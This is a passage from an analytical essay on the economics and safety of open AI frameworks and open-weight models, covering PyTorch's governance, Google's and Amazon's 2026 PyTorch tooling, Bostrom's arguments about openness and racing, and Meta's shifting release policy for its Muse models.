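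Another weakness is that the study also counts dozens of related code repositories, although the Linux Foundation took technical control of only PyTorch's main one. Nearly all of Google's commits, for example, went to a separate extension that connects PyTorch to Google's chips. In the main repository alone, the estimated effect falls to 6.3 points and is only marginally significant. Meta also kept some practical control, since as late as July 2024 only its employees could give final approval to changes.

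Nvidia's contributions fell, unlike those of the other chipmakers. Until March 2021, its chips were the only GPUs with full official support in PyTorch. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia already had enough influence to be safe from hold-up. Sharing control with its competitors may have given it less reason to contribute.

Total activity on PyTorch hardly increased, because Meta cut back. The chance that a Meta contributor was active in a given month rose to 15.8% during the transition, then fell to 12.4%, about where it had been before. Control theory predicts some withdrawal, since a company has less reason to invest in a project it no longer directs. But Meta chose the timing and may already have planned to do less, so the study can't establish that the move caused the drop.

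While Meta ran PyTorch alone, it could steer the project, but its sole control probably discouraged some of the companies whose help it wanted. Even so, people outside Meta made nearly three in ten of all commits, a substantial contribution to software that Meta uses in its own products. Nobody has worked out what those commits were worth to Meta, or what it cost to review them.

### The contest in 2026

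PyTorch still appears to be well ahead. *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian technology site, repeats an estimate that 85% of AI applications use PyTorch. The estimate is a rough guide at best, because the report gives no source for it and no comparable figures for TensorFlow or JAX.

Google's behaviour is better evidence. On 20 October 2026 it published the code of TorchTPU, which it developed with Meta to run PyTorch on TPUs, the specialised chips in Google's cloud. Simpson (2026) explains in *Introducing TorchTPU* that developers had associated TPUs with TensorFlow and JAX. Google had offered a way to run PyTorch on them since 2020, but it required changes to users' code, was slow to prepare programs and did not support PyTorch's usual method of running each line immediately.

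With TorchTPU, a developer should in principle only have to replace the word "cuda", which refers to Nvidia's chips, with "tpu". Google tested this on the 5,000 most downloaded models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The change gets a program running but does not guarantee the best speed. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) notes that some models may need a different design or custom code to reach that speed.

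Amazon did much the same for its Trainium chips a day earlier. Reuters' *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language* (2026) describes Amazon's TorchNeuron software as a challenge to Nvidia that lets PyTorch code run after one settings change. *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon is also releasing the software as open source.

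In 2017 the press described TensorFlow as Google's way of winning cloud customers. Nine years later Google is adapting its chips to PyTorch, which came from Facebook, because many of those customers use it. Google can do this without paying Meta or asking permission, so losing the contest between frameworks hurt Google less than it would have if PyTorch had been proprietary. The commercial gains from a free framework can also go to firms other than the one that wrote it. Meta's staff did most of the work on PyTorch, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon can all use it to sell computing.

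## Does self-interested openness serve the world, and will it last?

Bostrom argues that whether openness is good for the world depends on the time frame and on what a developer shares. He is mainly concerned with the long run, when AI may become far more capable than people.

### Near-term gains and a closer race

Bostrom is almost entirely in favour of openness in the near term. He expected the gain from spreading existing techniques to be small because so much AI research was already public, but he thought that, for the near term, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". This argument applies well to frameworks. He adds that free software has mostly appealed to technically skilled users, though other people benefit from the products those users build with it.

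Bostrom's long-term worry is that openness makes the race to build advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. The leader then can't stop to make its system safe without being overtaken. Bostrom imagines a safety method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A leader nine months ahead can do this work and still finish first. If openness cuts the lead to four months, a rival that skips the work will finish two months before the leader. A small lead also rules out safety measures that make a system much slower.

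Releasing a framework changes such a lead very little. It saves rivals the time of writing similar software, but the strongest rivals had engineers who could write their own, and in 2015 they could already use Torch or Theano. The firms kept their data and computers, the two inputs that Bostrom expects to matter most once everyone can use the code. He also thinks early openness is less risky than late openness, which applies well to software released in 2015, because information released long before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then anyway.

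Free frameworks made it easier for many people to learn to train neural networks, which probably sped up the whole field indirectly. Bostrom gives this less weight than the closeness of the race, since he expects extra openness to change the speed of progress only modestly. He is also unsure that faster progress is bad. It leaves less time for safety research, but almost 1% of the people now alive die each year, and those who die before advanced AI arrives would miss any benefits it brings.

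Some people hope that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check, but Bostrom replies that systems built from the same code may share the same flaw, and openness makes it easier for laboratories to share code. Frameworks pose a narrow version of this risk, because an error in how PyTorch calculates gradients could spoil training in many laboratories at once. But laboratories that use PyTorch still choose their own data, network designs and training goals, which largely determine how a system behaves. A shared framework is therefore unlikely to cause the flaws that worry Bostrom, which are failures to keep a system under human control.

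### From tools to trained models

Releasing an open-weight model, a trained model whose parameters anyone can download, differs from releasing a framework because it gives away the capability itself. Krakovna (2016) made a similar distinction in *Clopen AI*, soon after Bostrom's report appeared. Krakovna argued that developers should share papers and some code, which help others repeat and check results, but that releasing all the code needed to run an AI of human-level generality would be "extremely unsafe", since anyone with enough computing power could run it and it would be difficult to shut down. Frameworks are clearly on the safe side of this distinction. An open-weight model is ready to run, so the danger depends on what it can do.

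Bostrom's article predates the release of large language models, but his argument about racing applies more strongly to open weights than to frameworks because training is so expensive. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj estimate in *Old Moats for New Models* that the 350,000 Nvidia chips Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would cost about $10 billion at retail. A rival with only PyTorch needs a large cluster of its own to train a comparable model, but if it has the weights, it pays only to run or adapt the finished one.

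Even so, the weights only bring a rival level with the released model. As Azoulay and colleagues point out, Meta would still control the computers that train the next version. One release therefore narrows the leader's advantage for a while, and keeping it narrow would take repeated releases of models close to the best available.

The argument about shared flaws also gets stronger. In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg (2024) recommended Meta's largest Llama model for fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data) and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Models made this way can inherit the original's weaknesses. Meta can correct its next version but can't recall copies people have downloaded.

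Zuckerberg believes open models are safer on balance. He argues that outsiders can examine them for faults, and that closing the models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a model on a thumb drive. He concedes that individuals may one day use AI to create new kinds of harm, but expects governments and large institutions to stop them by running similar models on far more computers. He compares this to how Meta's stronger systems catch less sophisticated attackers on its social networks.

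This works only if defence is affordable. Bostrom imagines a case in which engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap but protecting against one remains prohibitively expensive. More computers might not help the defenders then, and the chance of a release would grow with the number of people who had the technology. We can't learn much about that case from experience with social networks.

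Bostrom partly agrees with Zuckerberg about scrutiny. Developers get clearer feedback on capability than on safety, so they can deceive themselves about safety more easily. Safety research may therefore gain more from outsiders than capability research does. A framework gives outsiders tools for their own experiments, but they need access to a company's model to look for faults in it.

### Do free frameworks entrench large firms?

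*Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) argues that free frameworks strengthen the companies that own them. Researchers who learn PyTorch or TensorFlow write models that fit easily into Meta's or Google's systems, so these companies can turn outside work into products. Google also gains cloud customers, and both companies get unpaid help with software whose direction they control.

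Widder and colleagues, who list a later version of their paper as accepted by Nature, argue that openness can't make the industry competitive by itself, because few companies own the computers needed to build large models and run them for many users. They take no position on whether openness is good in general. They began the work after noticing that large technology firms were among the loudest in asking regulators to exempt open source AI. Those firms would probably be less keen if openness threatened them. Zuckerberg, by contrast, says that several companies with closed models lobby governments against open source.

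Even if a company stops being open, it can't take back what it has released. Chatham House points out that TensorFlow and PyTorch are still open source, and that if their owners closed future versions, users could keep the current ones and develop them separately. PyTorch itself grew out of Torch, but it had the support of Facebook's engineers. Few universities or start-ups could pay for similar work, so the freedom to develop a separate version probably helps large companies most. An owner can also hand control to a foundation, as Meta did with PyTorch, although Meta's staff kept much of it in practice.

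Google's experience weakens the claim about frameworks. In 2023 Widder and colleagues described TensorFlow as a route to Google's chips. By 2026 Google was adapting those chips to PyTorch, but they were still worth renting out. Nvidia is in a similar position, since most model training in 2023 relied on CUDA, its proprietary software for programming its own chips. Owning the hardware and the closed software closest to it seems to have given companies more lasting power than owning a framework, which fits the paper's wider argument about computing power.

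Azoulay and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the economics of innovation. Following the economist David Teece, they ask whether a firm can stop others from using its knowledge, and whether it controls the other assets needed to sell a product. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin more than two decades after patents on its formulation expired, because they control assets such as their brands and distribution.

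For generative AI, they list six such assets:

- the computing environment for training
- the capacity to run models for customers
- safety procedures
- benchmarks
- private training data
- the data that a product's users generate

Frameworks appear in this list only as one part of the computing environment. A firm that gives them away keeps nearly everything else on the list, so Azoulay and colleagues expect a few firms to control the underlying models while newcomers build applications on top. Google's cloud, a complementary asset, therefore gave the company a reason to release TensorFlow and also meant that the release did little to threaten Google.

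Bostrom is less certain that openness favours the powerful. If computing power is the bottleneck, shared code makes influence follow existing wealth more closely. If the bottleneck is a few missing ideas, shared code helps small groups. He illustrates this with a model in which each researcher discovers each necessary idea at a rate r per year. A group of n researchers working for y years finds all k ideas with probability

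P = (1 − e^(−rny))^k

If r is 0.01, ten researchers are about 9.6 times as likely as one to find a single missing idea within a year, but about 875 times as likely to find three. Under complete secrecy, each side has to find all three ideas itself. If two are already public, the larger group's advantage falls from 875 times to 9.6. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing costs. But a free framework resembles one of the public ideas, because it spares a small group work that a large one could have done more easily.

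Figures from Mozilla's report on open source AI, quoted by Tech Policy Press, suggest that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. Mozilla campaigns for openness, and the figures concern models rather than frameworks. If they are roughly right, openness has given users a great deal without moving much revenue away from companies with closed products, a result that both Zuckerberg and his critics could cite.

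Even supporters of openness accept that it isn't enough. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), a response to Widder and colleagues, agrees that openness is not a "magic bullet" and calls for public investment in digital infrastructure. Azoulay and colleagues also favour policies that would spread computing power, data and similar assets more widely, though they expect strong political opposition. The framework releases did not include these assets.

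### Meta's changes of course

Azoulay and colleagues think the best hope for an open AI industry may be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness against its competitors. They had Meta in mind but doubted that it would stay open under competitive pressure. Meta's conduct since then is the best available test of whether openness ends when it no longer benefits the company.

Zuckerberg explained in 2024 why releasing Llama was good for Meta. The company wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. If other firms built tools and chips around Llama, Meta could use them too. He expected competing models to stay so close in quality that Meta would give up little advantage by releasing one. He also cited PyTorch and Meta's published data centre designs, and said the designs had saved billions of dollars as suppliers standardised on them.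 Selling access to models "isn't our business model", he said, so a free release didn't reduce Meta's revenue.

A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. He wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that AI beyond human ability would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised to release open models in the future. Meta then began to sell access. According to The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts*, the cheapest tier of Muse Spark 1.2 costs 20 cents per million tokens (word fragments) of output, on terms that give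 Meta the user's data.

On 10 August 2026 Meta partly reversed course. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Muse Spark 1.2 was then the most advanced model Meta had on the market (Nolan, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, 2026). In an essay for the occasion, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta), Zuckerberg asked whether everyone or only a few institutions will have access to superintelligence. He also argued that America needed open models to compete with Chinese ones.

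The commercial explanation fits much of this. Meta closed its best model shortly before it began charging for access, so the condition Zuckerberg had described in 2024 no longer held. The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 is harder to explain this way, because Meta was already selling that model, but it could still make commercial sense. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can pay for its models with advertising revenue, while some competitors depend on selling access. A free model could hurt them more than it hurts Meta. Nolan suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that is behind gives away less of an advantage.

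Safety is a plausible reason for some of Meta's caution. Zuckerberg raised it months before Meta sold access to Muse Spark, and it would explain why Meta released a small model first. But if Muse Spark 1.2 was safe enough to release, it's hard to see why its weaker predecessor was too dangerous four months earlier, unless Meta needed the time for testing.

Cost is a weaker explanation. Meta had spent heavily on the new laboratory and had good reason to want some of the money back, but its low prices don't suggest that it was in a hurry. Zuckerberg gave a more mundane account in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, saying that Meta would resume open releases now that the laboratory was "up and running". A reorganisation could well delay a release, but Meta still launched a closed model in the meantime.

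Commercial position probably explains more of Meta's decisions to release or withhold models than safety or cost does. But the prediction is difficult to refute, because an observer can always say that openness was in Meta's commercial interest when it released a model and wasn't when it held one back. A proper test would need Meta's own estimates of that interest from before each decision.

Companies have kept their frameworks open much more consistently than their models. Google kept TensorFlow open after most researchers had stopped using it, and PyTorch stayed open while Meta was closing its best models. Leaving code public costs little, and closing a framework would gain a company little, because users could keep the last free version and improve it themselves. Users can keep an old model too, but few can afford to train a successor that keeps up with the best. A company can therefore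 end its openness about models just by withholding the next one.

Bostrom hopes that openness could make the race to develop advanced AI less dangerous, because developers who trusted that they would share in the benefits even if they lost would have less reason to put speed before safety. He notes that a developer might prefer to start open and close later, to get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later risks. But openness that a developer can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits of advanced AI. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was "committed to open source AI", and less than two years later it kept its best model closed. PyTorch is a more credible commitment, but only to share a tool. Meta has since promised that an independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them, but as Axios describes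 the board's powers, it could not make Meta release anything.
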